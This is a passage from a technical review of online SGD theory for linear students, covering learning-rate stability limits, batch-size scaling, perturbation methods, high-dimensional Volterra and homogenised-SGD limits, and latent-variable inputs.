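Bordelon and Pehlevan give a simpler condition, based on the sum of the *squared* eigenvalues, that is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. With eigenvalues 1/k and N = 1,000, it allows any η up to 0.76, three times the true limit.

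The function h also gives the final error under label noise, L_∞ = σ²h/(1 − h), which diverges at the threshold. To keep the excess loss below a tenth of the label noise, h must stay below 1/11. Since h is about η Tr Σ/2 for small η, η must stay below about 0.18/Tr Σ. The trace is the average squared length of an input, so a few hundred examples are usually enough to estimate it well, without computing any eigenvectors. At small η, the noise leaves a mean squared error of about ησ²/2 in the weights along every eigenvector. Errors along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues add little to the loss on the training distribution, but they would matter if the inputs later varied more in those directions.

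Much of this was already known. Valeyre traces the stability condition to work on the least-mean-squares filter by Horowitz and Senne (1981) and by Feuer and Weinstein (1985). Filter engineers call the ratio L_∞/σ² the misadjustment and use η < 2/Tr Σ as a rule of thumb. Valeyre contributes a short proof and an explicit account of how the limit depends on N and on batch size. He presents this account as new to the statistical-physics literature on learning, but says that work on least-squares regression had already established the roles of the trace and the batch size under broader assumptions.

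### Batches and the number of examples

Averaging the gradient over m fresh examples divides its noise by m. For uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the factor per update is (1 − η)² + (N + 1)η²/m, so the stability limit is

η < 2m/(N + m + 1),

and the fastest rate is again half of it. While m is much smaller than N, the limit grows in proportion to m. This gives the linear scaling rule that practitioners use, which multiplies the learning rate by the same number as the batch size. For N = 100, ten updates with single examples at η = 0.01 multiply the loss by 0.906, and one update with a batch of ten at η = 0.1 multiplies it by 0.911. Once m is well above N, the limit saturates at 2, the value for gradient descent on the average loss.

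For correlated Gaussian inputs, Valeyre shows that the limit solves

the sum over k of ηλ_k / (2m − (m + 1)ηλ_k) = 1.

The learning-rate limit starts to saturate when the batch size m is near the effective rank. With eigenvalues 1/k², increasing the batch size from one to ten raises the limit from 0.61 to 1.66, and no batch size can raise it above 2. *Momentum in large-batch training* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that, for power-law spectra that decay faster than 1/k, the limit stays of order one however large the batch.

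Larger batches always lower the expected loss after a given number of *updates*, but they use more data. For a fixed number of examples and isotropic inputs, Bordelon and Pehlevan show that a batch size of m = 1 is best. At the fastest learning rate, each update multiplies the loss by (N + 1)/(N + m + 1), so the logarithm of the loss falls by ln(1 + m/(N + 1))/m per example, which decreases as m grows. (The derivative in their paper has a sign error, but the conclusion holds.) The table shows how the loss increases with batch size for N = 100 after 1,000 examples, using the fastest learning rate for each batch size.

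| Batch size | Updates | Fastest η | Loss relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0098 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.090 | 0.00008 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.092 |

Training with batches of ten takes about 4 per cent more examples than single-example training to reach the same loss, but roughly a tenth of the updates. Batches of ten are the better choice on hardware that processes the ten examples in parallel.

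For power-law features and for random nonlinear features of MNIST, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that an intermediate batch size gave the lowest loss after 100 examples. They held η fixed while varying m, so this finding does not contradict the isotropic result. A two-direction example with eigenvalues (1, 0.1) and task powers (1, 1) shows the effect. At η = 0.6, close to the single-example limit of 0.66, the expected loss after 20 examples is 0.204 for m = 1, 0.049 for m = 2 and 0.069 for m = 4. The batch of two gives the lowest loss because single examples are too noisy for so large a step. Lowering η to 0.4 reduces the loss for m = 1 to 0.038, while no learning rate brings the loss for m = 2 below about 0.049.

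An intermediate batch size is best when the learning rate is fixed at a high value, and m = 1 may be best when the rate is tuned for each batch size. Bordelon and Pehlevan reach the same conclusion for general spectra by optimising a lower bound on the loss, which does not prove it. Their estimate of the best batch size at a fixed rate grows with the sum of squared eigenvalues, and is also m = 1 for small enough rates.

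Label noise further favours larger batches. In a long run on noisy labels, the best learning rate is well below the stability limit, and the loss for a given number of examples depends mostly on the ratio η/m. Raising η and m by the same factor therefore reduces the number of updates with little effect on the loss, until η reaches its limit. *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) proves a version of this for tuned schedules, showing that up to a critical batch size the best achievable loss depends only on the total number of examples.

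Wang and colleagues calculate how this critical batch size grows with the number of examples D when both the spectrum and the target follow power laws. With a constant learning rate, it scales as D^(s/(s+1)), where a larger s means that more of the target lies along high-variance directions. If s = 1, four times as much data allows a batch twice as large. Standard (Polyak) momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous update to the current one, raises the critical size to about D^((2s+1)/(2s+2)) but does not improve the best achievable scaling of the loss with D. When they trained an 18-layer image classifier on ImageNet, momentum also maintained accuracy up to much larger batches than plain SGD did.

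### Typical runs and a test on a language model

All these limits apply to the expected loss, which rare runs can dominate. Typical runs diverge at a higher learning rate, but with N = 100 isotropic Gaussian inputs that rate is only about 0.1 per cent above the limit of 2/(N + 2).

The gap between the curvature where the variance diverges and the curvature where typical runs diverge is wider when one direction dominates. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) finds that batch noise lowers the first to somewhat below 2/η, while typical runs can stay bounded up to about the same distance above 2/η. A run that stays bounded past the variance limit may still have very large spikes in its loss.

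To see whether similar limits apply to a real network, Meterez, Nair and colleagues trained a language model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens. At several points in training they replaced the loss with a local quadratic approximation, froze the scaling that the Adam optimiser applies to each weight, and continued with learning rates and batch sizes from a quarter to four times the original values. Most of the training took place within a factor of two of the stability boundary, and no model exceeded it by more than that factor. Runs with a decaying learning rate moved away from the boundary during the decay. As in the linear formula, the boundary depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size for smaller batches (1 and 64 sequences) and on the learning rate alone for larger ones (1,024 sequences).

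The agreement has limits. The 1 per cent of sequences with the most extreme curvature had to be removed first, because otherwise nearly every setting diverged after a single spike. Gaussian inputs do not produce such outliers. In some cases, halving both the learning rate and the batch size made a stable run unstable. This cannot happen under mean-square stability, which suggests that some runs were stable only in the typical sense.

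### Gradients estimated by perturbation

The calculation extends to students that cannot compute a gradient, such as analog circuits without the wiring to send errors backwards. Node perturbation needs only random noise on the M outputs, and *weight perturbation* applies the same trial-and-error rule to all MN weights. Werfel and colleagues derived the stability limit of each for isotropic inputs.

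| Method | Stability limit | Examples per e-fold fall in loss, N = 20, M = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient of each example | 2/(N + 2) | 22 |
| Node perturbation | 2/((M + 2)(N + 2)) | 594 |
| Weight perturbation | 2/((MN + 2)(N + 2)) | 11,044 |

The last column assumes the fastest rate for each method and ignores the small constant error that the perturbations leave. Node perturbation is slower than the exact gradient by a factor of about M, and weight perturbation is slower still by a further factor of about N. Both are slower because they use a single number, the change in error, to update every perturbed quantity. Only one component of the random perturbation points along the gradient, and the student must average out the others. Werfel and colleagues found that the slowdown is proportional to the number of perturbed quantities, rather than to its square root as an earlier analysis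 had concluded. Perturbing one weight at a time does not help, because each step can be larger but each weight is updated less often.

The slowdown appears only when the learning rate is the bottleneck. If η is far below 1/(MN²) and the perturbations are tiny, all three methods have the same learning curve, because their average updates are identical and the extra noise is negligible.

Recent papers agree that perturbation-based gradient estimates are noisy but disagree about how much the noise matters for training. *An Educated Guess* (2026) finds that the number of perturbations needed to estimate the gradient to a given accuracy grows with the number of parameters. Node perturbation reduces the variance, though less in convolutional networks, where many connections share one weight. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) concludes that this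 variance makes many gradient-free methods impractical for training networks from scratch.

Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, directly measured how long convolutional networks of different sizes took to learn to classify images of clothing. The number of perturbations needed to estimate the gradient grew in proportion to the number of weights for weight perturbation, and to the square root of that number for node perturbation. But the time to reach 80 per cent accuracy varied by less than a factor of ten, while network size varied by a factor of more than a thousand. At a million parameters, node perturbation was only about twice as fast as weight perturbation, partly because convolutional layers can have more nodes than weights. One layer had 480 weights and 37,632 nodes.

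These results do not contradict the linear theory, because widening a network leaves the images and the task unchanged. Werfel and colleagues called isotropic inputs a kind of worst case and expected better scaling when the problem is effectively lower-dimensional. The experiment did not test that explanation, however. The 80 per cent target was also modest, since one network of this kind reached 91.6 per cent.

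A noisy gradient still slows training when the target accuracy is high. Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, trained a network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits. After ten passes through the data, weight perturbation reached 90.2 per cent accuracy and ordinary gradient training reached 97.4 per cent. Weight perturbation approached 97 per cent with batches of 4,000, but only after about 30,000 passes. Both methods reused the same images many times, so the comparison shows the effect of a noisy gradient but does not test the online formulas.

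## Letting the input dimension go to infinity

A linear student with Gaussian inputs has an exact formula for its expected loss at every N, but an approximation for large N is still useful. The exact formula describes only the average over training sequences, while at large N almost every run stays close to that average. The equations also become shorter, and for many non-Gaussian inputs they depend only on the covariance instead of all the fourth moments. The same method extends to students with hidden units or nonlinear outputs, which have no known closed solution at finite N.

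### Scaling the learning rate and time

With N uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the expected loss diverges once η exceeds 2/(N + 2), so any fixed learning rate becomes too large as N grows. The limit therefore uses

η = γ/N and α = t/N,

where γ stays constant and α is the number of examples seen per input. For N = 1,000 and γ = 1, the learning rate is 0.001 and α = 5 means 5,000 examples. Each update changes the expected loss by a fraction of order 1/N, and N updates make up one unit of α, so the loss becomes a smooth function of α as N grows.

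The teacher's length |w*| stays fixed, which keeps the labels the same size at every N. Individual weights are then of order 1/√N. Goldt and colleagues use weights of order 1 and divide w·x by √N instead, which gives the same learning curve for the same γ. A fixed batch size m also leaves the curve unchanged if γ grows in proportion to m and α is still based on the number of examples.

### From two overlaps to one equation

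Three numbers determine the excess loss of a linear student with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1:

R = w·w*, Q = |w|² and T = |w*|².

The order parameters are R = w·w*, the overlap between the student's weights and the teacher's, and Q = |w|², the student's squared length. The teacher's squared length, T = |w*|², is constant, and the excess loss is L = |w − w*|² = Q − 2R + T.

Write e = w·x − y for the student's error on a new example. The update subtracts (γ/N) x e from the weights, so the overlaps change by

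R ← R − (γ/N) e (w*·x),

Q ← Q − (2γ/N) e (w·x) + (γ²/N²) e² |x|².

Averaging over the new example gives ⟨e (w*·x)⟩ = R − T and ⟨e (w·x)⟩ = Q − R. In the last term, |x|² is a sum of N squares with mean 1 and varies by only about √(2/N) of its size, so N can take its place. The average of e² is L + σ². One update advances α by 1/N, and dividing by this amount gives

dR/dα = γ(T − R),

dQ/dα = 2γ(R − Q) + γ²(L + σ²).

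Since L = Q − 2R + T, subtracting twice the first equation from the second gives an equation for the excess loss alone:

dL/dα = −γ(2 − γ)L + γ²σ².

Its solution is

L(α) = L_∞ + (L₀ − L_∞) exp(−γ(2 − γ)α), with L_∞ = γσ²/(2 − γ).

The derivation treats the steps as continuous and replaces N + 2 in the exact formula with N. For γ = 1, α = 5, no label noise and a starting loss of 1, the limit gives a loss of e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.00674, while the exact value is 0.00727 for N = 100 and 0.00679 for N = 1,000. The relative error at γ = 1 is about 1.5α/N, and the limit is slightly too low at every stable γ.

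R and Q also show why a large step can increase the loss. Suppose the student starts at zero, T = 1 and the labels are noiseless. At α = 1, γ = 1.5 gives a larger overlap with the teacher than γ = 1 (R = 0.78 against 0.63), but also a larger loss (0.47 against 0.37). The larger steps build up more random weight perpendicular to the teacher's, which contributes 0.42 of the loss for γ = 1.5 but only 0.23 for γ = 1.

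The same approach works with hidden units. Goldt and colleagues trained students with several linear hidden units whose outputs are added. Every unit receives the same update, so n units move the total weight n times as far, and the final excess loss is the formula above with γ replaced by nγ. (Their error includes a factor of ½, so their values are half as large.) The extra units don't let the student represent any new functions, and they amplify the label noise.

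Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, explain that for nonlinear units, such a reduction requires the weighted sums entering the teacher's and student's units to be approximately Gaussian. The central limit theorem often ensures this even when the inputs are not Gaussian.

### Smaller and larger steps

Setting η = γ/N keeps both the average gradient and the gradient noise in the equation. If η shrinks faster than 1/N, γ tends to zero and only gradient flow remains, in which the student follows the average gradient in infinitely small steps. If η shrinks more slowly than 1/N, γ eventually exceeds 2 and the loss diverges.

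The table compares learning rates at the same total amount of learning, ηt = γα = 3. Gradient flow would give the same loss for every learning rate.

| γ | Examples needed | Noiseless loss relative to the start | Final excess loss with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (gradient flow) | no finite multiple of N | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 30N | 0.0033 | 0.053σ² |
| 1 | 3N | 0.050 | σ² |
| 1.9 | 1.6N | 0.74 | 19σ² |
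| 2.1 | 1.4N | 1.35 | diverges |

Gradient flow is a fair approximation at γ = 0.1, but at γ = 1 it underestimates the noiseless loss by a factor of 20. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) makes the same criticism of gradient flow and, for a network with a simple product structure, derives a deterministic limit that keeps the finite step. In *SGD in the Large*, Paquette, Lee and colleagues (2021) similarly criticise the usual stochastic differential equations for SGD for assuming a step size close to zero, when practitioners make it as large as they can.

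### How closely one run follows the average

For a noiseless student, each example multiplies the loss by a random factor that differs from 1 by order 1/N. Over αN examples, these differences add up to a relative spread between runs of about

γ(2 − γ)√(2α/N).

At γ = 1 and α = 5, this gives a spread of 32 per cent for N = 100, as found earlier, 10 per cent for N = 1,000 and 3 per cent for N = 10,000. The spread shrinks as 1/√N, while the error of the limiting formula shrinks as 1/N. At N = 100, the exact mean and the limit differ by only 8 per cent, which is too small a difference to detect in one run.

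With noisy labels, the excess loss of a run keeps fluctuating around L_∞, with a standard deviation of about √(2/N) times L_∞, or 14 per cent of L_∞ for N = 100. Deviations decay over a time of about 1/(γ(2 − γ)) in units of α. The fluctuations follow an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is random motion with a steady pull back to the mean.

In simulations, single runs stay close to the predicted curves. *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* (Paquette, Adlam and colleagues, 2022) shows this by plotting the theory for fresh examples next to one run with 2,000 Gaussian inputs and another with 6,000 random nonlinear features of car and aeroplane images. The second run is stronger evidence because its features are not Gaussian.

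### Correlated inputs and the Volterra equation

When the inputs have unequal variances, R and Q no longer form a closed system. The loss depends on w·Σw*, whose rate of change involves w·Σ²w*, and so on. It is simpler to follow the mean squared error c_k along each eigenvector, as in the finite-N recursion.

For single examples, the matrix that advances these errors is

A = I − 2ηΛ + 2η²Λ² + η²λλᵀ.

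Half of the Λ² term comes from squaring the average gradient step and half from gradient noise. For direction k, it is smaller than the term −2ηλ_k by a factor of ηλ_k, which vanishes as N grows if the eigenvalues stay bounded. The λλᵀ term has the same power of η, but it collects errors from all N directions, so it remains. Dropping only the Λ² term and including label noise gives

dc_k/dα = −2γλ_k c_k + (γ²/N) λ_k (L + σ²).

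Solving each equation as though L were known, multiplying by λ_k and adding over k gives one equation for the excess loss:

L(α) = G(α) + ∫₀^α K(α − s) [L(s) + σ²] ds,

where G(α) is the sum of λ_k v_k² exp(−2γλ_k α), and K(u) is γ²/N times the sum of λ_k² exp(−2γλ_k u).

This is a Volterra equation, because the unknown function also appears inside an integral over the past. G is the excess loss that gradient flow would leave. The integral adds gradient noise from every earlier time s, in proportion to the total error at that time. The memory kernel K(α − s) measures how much of that noise still contributes to the loss at α. Collins–Woodfin and Paquette derived this equation for one-pass SGD.

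For example, let half of the inputs have variance 1.8 and half 0.2, and spread a task power of 1 evenly over all the eigenvectors. With γ = 1 and no label noise, the kernel is

K(u) = 1.62 exp(−3.6u) + 0.02 exp(−0.4u),

and the solution is

L(α) = 0.220 exp(−0.36α) + 0.780 exp(−2α).

In the limit, the excess loss at α = 5 is 0.0363. Gradient flow alone would leave 0.0135, so accumulated noise accounts for most of the excess loss. The exact recursion for N = 100 gives 0.0374, about 3 per cent more than the limit.

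For a Gaussian linear student, a computer can run the exact recursion just as easily. The Volterra equation is more useful for reading off general results. The area under the kernel is

h = γ Tr Σ/(2N) = η Tr Σ/2.

This is the small-η form of the function h that set the exact stability limit for correlated inputs. As before, the noiseless loss decays if h < 1, which now means η < 2/Tr Σ, and label noise leaves an excess loss of σ²h/(1 − h).

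The kernel also determines the final rate of decay. *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (2022) identifies the Volterra equation as a renewal equation, a type used to describe populations in which each generation produces the next. Here, the loss at one time produces noise that raises the loss later, and h is the total amount that each unit of loss produces. The decay rate is the x for which the area under exp(xu)K(u) equals 1. In the example, this condition is 1.62/(3.6 − x) + 0.02/(0.4 − x) = 1, which gives x = 0.36, somewhat slower than the 0.4 of gradient flow. Paquette and colleagues call x the Malthusian exponent, and the loss diverges if x is negative.

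### Replacing SGD with a diffusion

Collins–Woodfin and Paquette reach the Volterra equation through a stochastic differential equation called homogenised SGD. In the notation used here, it is

dW = −γΣ(W − w*) dα + γ√((L(W) + σ²)Σ/N) dB,

where B is N-dimensional Brownian motion, whose coordinates receive independent Gaussian increments of variance dα. The first term is gradient flow. The second adds random motion that is stronger when the student's total error is larger and along directions in which the inputs vary more.

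A single step of SGD moves the weights only along the current input, so it looks quite different from the diffusion that approximates it. The two processes still agree on quadratic functions of the weights, such as the loss, the squared length, and the error on test data with another covariance. The approximation needs a high dimension rather than the small step size that ordinary diffusion approximations need, and it remains valid up to the stability threshold.

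As N grows, the factor 1/N makes the noise along each eigenvector negligible, but the loss adds up N such contributions. The loss therefore follows an almost deterministic path, although noise still affects it.

The proof by Collins–Woodfin and Paquette requires the following:

- The labels come from a linear teacher with independent, mean-zero noise whose tails are about as light as a Gaussian's.
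- The largest eigenvalue of Σ stays bounded as N grows.
- The projection of x onto any fixed direction has light tails, and every quadratic form xᵀBx stays close to its mean with high probability (the Hanson–Wright inequality).
- The learning rate is γ/N, where γ is constant or varies smoothly with α.

When B is the identity, the third condition means that examples have nearly equal lengths. Inputs with independent, light-tailed coordinates satisfy it, even after multiplication by a matrix that gives them any bounded covariance. Some random nonlinear features do too. The inputs therefore do not have to be Gaussian, whereas the exact recursion requires Gaussian inputs.

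### What has been proved

For two-layer networks, the theorem of Goldt and colleagues bounds the expected distance between the order parameters and the solution of the differential equations by C/√N, up to any fixed α. It assumes independent standard Gaussian inputs, a fixed number of hidden units, and a bounded activation function with bounded first and second derivatives. A linear activation is unbounded, so the theorem excludes the linear student, although their formula for linear networks matched simulations. (Anyone who codes their overlap equations should define the error as teacher minus student. The printed signs are wrong for the opposite definition, which the paper gives.)

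The result of Collins–Woodfin and Paquette covers the linear student. Up to any fixed α, the values of any suitably normalised quadratic function under SGD and homogenised SGD differ by at most order N^(−1/2+9ε), where ε is a small constant that enters the tail conditions. The probability that this bound fails shrinks faster than any inverse power of N. The two processes use independent randomness, so they can only agree if both stay close to the same deterministic path. The theorem therefore also proves that single runs concentrate around that path.

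Paquette and colleagues obtained the one-pass equation in 2022 by letting the size of a reused data set go to infinity. Their argument connected the limiting equations to each other but did not establish a direct link to one-pass SGD.

In *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes*, Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues (2023) extended the method to losses that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs, such as logistic regression. The inputs must be Gaussian but can have any bounded covariance. A small set of differential equations for each eigenvector of the covariance replaces the single equation for c_k. In a simulation of logistic regression with 1,000 inputs, they varied the largest eigenvalue while keeping the average at 1. In every case, the student stopped approaching the teacher at γ ≈ 12.

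The linear equations show why the average eigenvalue matters. Adding the equations for c_k over all k gives, without label noise,

d|w − w*|²/dα = −γ(2 − γ Tr Σ/N)L.

The student therefore approaches the teacher whenever γ is below 2 divided by the average eigenvalue, however the errors are distributed.

These theorems establish the path that runs follow but do not describe the fluctuations around it, which can determine whether some nonlinear students learn at all. A student with random initial weights has an overlap R with the teacher of only about 1/√N. A linear student still learns from this start, because dR/dα = γ(T − R) is positive at R = 0. But if teacher and student both square their weighted sums (phase retrieval), R = 0 is a fixed point of the limiting equations, which predict that the student never finds the teacher's direction.

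Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, multiplies the overlap by √N to study the dynamics near this fixed point. The behaviour depends on the information exponent, which is the lowest degree above zero that appears in the activation function's Hermite expansion. This exponent is 1 for a linear function and 2 for a square. Rangriz treats exponents of 2 and above, which excludes the linear case. For exponents of 3 and above, with the student's length at its own fixed point, the rescaled overlap follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process that keeps returning to zero. For an exponent of 2, it may return to zero or move away, and in phase retrieval the learning rate and label noise determine which happens.

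Rangriz also finds a largest usable step size, above which the length of a student with no overlap diverges. For noiseless phase retrieval, this limit is γ ≈ 0.18 in the convention used here, far below the limit of 2 for a linear student.

### When the limit is a poor guide

The Volterra equation omits the Λ² term, which matters when one or a few directions account for much of the total variance. Its stability limit, 2/Tr Σ, is too high by a factor of at most 1 + 2/R_eff, where R_eff is the effective rank, so the error is below 10 per cent when the effective rank is above 20.

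| Eigenvalues, N = 1,000 | Effective rank | Exact critical η | Critical η in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| all equal to 1 | 1,000 | 0.001996 | 0.002000 |
| 1/√k | 61.8 | 0.0322 | 0.0324 |
| 1/k | 7.5 | 0.250 | 0.267 |
| 1/k² | 1.6 | 0.61 | 1.22 |

When the eigenvalues decay as 1/k², adding inputs leaves the effective rank, the ratio of the trace to the largest eigenvalue, at 1.6. The noise would vanish as N grows if η = γ/N, while the Λ² term would remain if η were constant. The finite-N recursion is therefore the right one to use here. For a fixed data set, Paquette and colleagues assume in their 2022 paper that the effective rank grows at least as a power of the dimension, which excludes both 1/k and 1/k² spectra.

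The limiting formula can be very inaccurate when N is small and γ is near the stability threshold. The exact stability condition for uncorrelated inputs is γ < 2N/(N + 2), which gives γ < 1.82 for N = 20. At γ = 1.9, the limiting formula predicts that a noiseless student's loss falls to 15 per cent of its starting value by α = 10, but the exact expected loss rises to about 5.5 times its starting value. The error from small N is smaller far from the threshold.

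**Examples differ greatly in size.** A random scale shared by all of an example's inputs does the most harm, as in the earlier case where half of the examples were blank. If x is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random number s with ⟨s²⟩ = 1, the noise term γ²L becomes γ²⟨s⁴⟩L and the stability limit falls from 2 to 2/⟨s⁴⟩. For the half-blank examples, ⟨s⁴⟩ = 2, so the limit is γ = 1 however large N is. For a multivariate Student distribution with five degrees of freedom, ⟨s⁴⟩ = 3. With four or fewer degrees of freedom, the expected loss is infinite after one update. A histogram of |x|² divided by its mean is a quick check, since it should be narrow and centred on 1.

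**Training lasts much longer than N steps.** The theorem for the linear student covers runs of up to (N log N)/C examples, where C depends on Σ, and its error bound grows exponentially with α. For N = 10,000, this limit is α = 9.2/C. Under gradient flow with γ = 1, the squared error along an eigenvector with λ_k = 0.01 falls by a factor of e only at α = 50, so the theorem does not cover the time needed to learn it. The formula may still be accurate at such times, and the exact recursion can be used to check. *Statistical Inference for Linear Functionals of Online Least-squares SGD* (2025) addresses longer runs, of more than N^(1+δ) steps for some positive δ.

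### Why the mean can diverge when typical runs converge

The loss of a noiseless student is a product of random factors, one for each example. The mean loss grows or shrinks according to the average factor. A typical run instead follows the average logarithm of the factor, because the logarithm of the loss is a sum to which the law of large numbers applies. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average logarithm, so the mean loss lies above the loss of a typical run.

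Suppose each step either doubles a weight or sets it to zero, with equal probability. A weight that starts at 1 reaches zero with probability 1, even though its mean square after t steps is (½·4)^t = 2^t. A student with a single standard Gaussian input and η = 1 behaves similarly. Each example multiplies the squared weight error by (1 − x²)², which has mean 2 but mean logarithm −0.83. After 20 examples, the mean squared error has grown about a millionfold, while the squared error in a typical run has shrunk to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its starting value. Typical runs of this student converge for η up to about 2.42, although the expected loss diverges once η exceeds 2/3.

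The Lyapunov exponent is the average growth rate of the logarithm of the weight error. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that typical runs converge if and only if this exponent is negative. For nonlinear networks, *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) reviews a theorem that a solution that fits all the data is locally stable if its Lyapunov exponent is negative and unstable if it is positive, provided that the solution meets a regularity condition.

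In high dimensions, the typical loss is close to the mean loss because each example changes the loss by only a small fraction. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs and large N, a noiseless student's median loss is about exp(−γ²(2 − γ)²α/N) times the mean. At γ = 1, N = 100 and α = 5, the median is 5 per cent below the mean. After N² examples, it is only 37 per cent of the mean, though by then the loss is usually too small to matter. When one eigenvalue of the input covariance dominates, the student behaves more like one with a single input, and the gap between median and mean can be large at any N.

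*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) includes a simulation with a large step size in which a few large values pulled the mean of 500 runs away from the band containing the middle half of the runs. Averaging more runs only delays the problem. In *On the learning mechanism of adaptive filters*, Nascimento and Sayed found that averaged curves for a filter with one weight fall at one rate initially and faster later. At first the sample includes enough runs with large values to estimate the mean, but as training continues those runs become too rare to appear in it. Nascimento and Sayed recommend checking stability both in the mean-square sense and for almost every run, especially when the step size is large.

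## Inputs driven by few hidden variables: the limit N_x ≫ N_s

In the previous section's limit, each added input brings a new direction of variation. Real inputs are often numerous but vary together because a few hidden variables drive them all. In that case, the number of examples a linear student needs depends on the number of hidden variables, N_s, and hardly at all on the number of inputs, N_x.

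### A teacher with hidden variables

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, generates both the inputs and the labels from a vector s of N_s hidden (latent) variables. Each example has a fresh s, whose entries are independent standard Gaussians, and

x = As, y = Bs.

The matrix A has N_x rows and N_s columns, and B has one row for each output. Hiratani draws the entries of both from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/N_s, so each input and label has variance of about 1. The student is given x and y but not s, A or B. As before, we need to follow only one output, with label y = b·s and |b|² = 1.

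Taking N_s ≪ N_x assumes that the inputs fill only N_s of the N_x available directions, and that they vary about equally along each of these. In symbols,

AᵀA ≈ (N_x/N_s) I.

Each entry of AᵀA is a sum over all N_x inputs. The terms are squares with mean 1/N_s on the diagonal and products with mean zero off the diagonal.

### Online SGD in N_s dimensions

Hiratani's results are for a student that follows the average gradient until it converges. No published paper seems to apply the limit to plain online SGD, but the calculation is short.

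The student's prediction is w·x = (Aᵀw)·s. As long as N_x is at least N_s, some weights w* satisfy Aᵀw* = b and reproduce every label. Define

q = Aᵀ(w − w*),

which has only N_s entries. The student's error on an example is q·s, and the expected squared error is |q|². Multiplying the SGD update by Aᵀ gives

q ← q − η AᵀA s (q·s) ≈ q − η′ s (q·s), with η′ = ηN_x/N_s.

This is the update of a student with N_s uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and learning rate η′. Each example therefore multiplies the expected loss by the isotropic factor 1 − 2η′ + (N_s + 2)η′².

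For N_s = 10 and N_x = 1,000, the best learning rate is η′ = 1/12, or η = 0.00083, and each example multiplies the loss by 11/12. After 100 examples, 0.02 per cent of the loss remains. With 1,000 uncorrelated inputs and the best learning rate for them, 90 per cent would remain.

Learning is faster here because all of the input variance lies along ten directions, each with an eigenvalue of about 100, so a step of the same size removes far more of the error. The best η is 0.00083, slightly less than the 0.0010 for 1,000 uncorrelated inputs. The two values are close because the total variance of the inputs, which largely sets the limit on η, is the same in both cases. Doubling the number of inputs would halve the best η and leave the learning curve unchanged.

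A layer of fixed random linear units has the same structure. In one of the models of *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025), such a layer turns D inputs into N features, and only the weights on the features are trainable. There D corresponds to N_s and N to N_x. By the calculation above, widening the random layer far beyond the number of inputs would not change how many fresh examples the student needs. (The paper itself draws its batches repeatedly from a finite training set.)

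The spread between runs depends on N_s, so a large N_x does not make single runs predictable. With ten hidden variables and the best learning rate, the standard deviation of the loss after 100 examples is about 1.7 times its mean, and most runs therefore end well below the mean. For 1,000 uncorrelated inputs, the standard deviation is 1.4 per cent of the mean.

The student's weights never change along the remaining N_x − N_s directions because the inputs have zero variance there, which is also why Valeyre leaves such directions out of his recursion. The initial weights along these directions have no effect on the loss until the input distribution changes.

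When N_s is the number of hidden variables, N_x ≫ N_s describes a task that is easy to learn. Some papers instead use N_s for the number of *samples*, so the same inequality means that the student has far fewer examples than inputs. With uncorrelated inputs and the best learning rate, the loss is then still about 1 − N_s/N_x of its starting value, or 99 per cent for 10 examples and 1,000 inputs. In *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026), N_s is the number of hidden units in the student.

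### How small the ratio must be

Hiratani calculates how much AᵀA varies around its mean. As a fraction of N_x/N_s, the standard deviation is 1/√N_x for an off-diagonal entry and √(2/N_x) for a diagonal entry. With N_x = 1,000, these are about 3 and 4 per cent.

Such small errors can be misleading, because a matrix with many of them can still be far from the identity. Averaged over the hidden variables, the squared deviation is (N_s + 1)/N_x, which depends on the ratio of the two dimensions. The eigenvalues show the same thing. When N_s and N_x are both large, the eigenvalues of (N_s/N_x)AᵀA fill the range

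(1 − √(N_s/N_x))² to (1 + √(N_s/N_x))²,

by a standard result of random-matrix theory, the Marchenko–Pastur law. With a million inputs and half a million hidden variables, each entry is accurate to about 0.1 per cent, yet the largest eigenvalue is 34 times the smallest.

Unequal eigenvalues slow the student down. The last column of the table comes from solving the Volterra equation for this range of eigenvalues, with η = 1/N_x and a teacher whose b has no preferred direction.

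| N_s/N_x | Eigenvalues of (N_s/N_x)AᵀA | Loss left after 5N_s examples |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 0.67% |
| 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.71% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 8.8% |

At a ratio of 0.01, the limit is accurate to about 5 per cent at this point in training. At a ratio of 0.5, it is wrong by a factor of 13, because the student has hardly begun to learn the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. The error also grows as training continues. In the example with 10 hidden variables and 1,000 inputs, the spread of the eigenvalues raises the loss by about a tenth after 100 examples.

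When N_s/N_x is too large for the limit to be accurate, the exact recursion still applies. It uses the eigenvalues of the input covariance AAᵀ. N_s of these are the eigenvalues of AᵀA, and the rest are zero.

### Noise in the inputs

Measured inputs rarely lie exactly in an N_s-dimensional subspace. Suppose each input component also has independent Gaussian noise of variance τ², so x = As + ξ, while the label still depends only on s. The input covariance then has N_s eigenvalues near N_x/N_s + τ² and N_x − N_s eigenvalues equal to τ².

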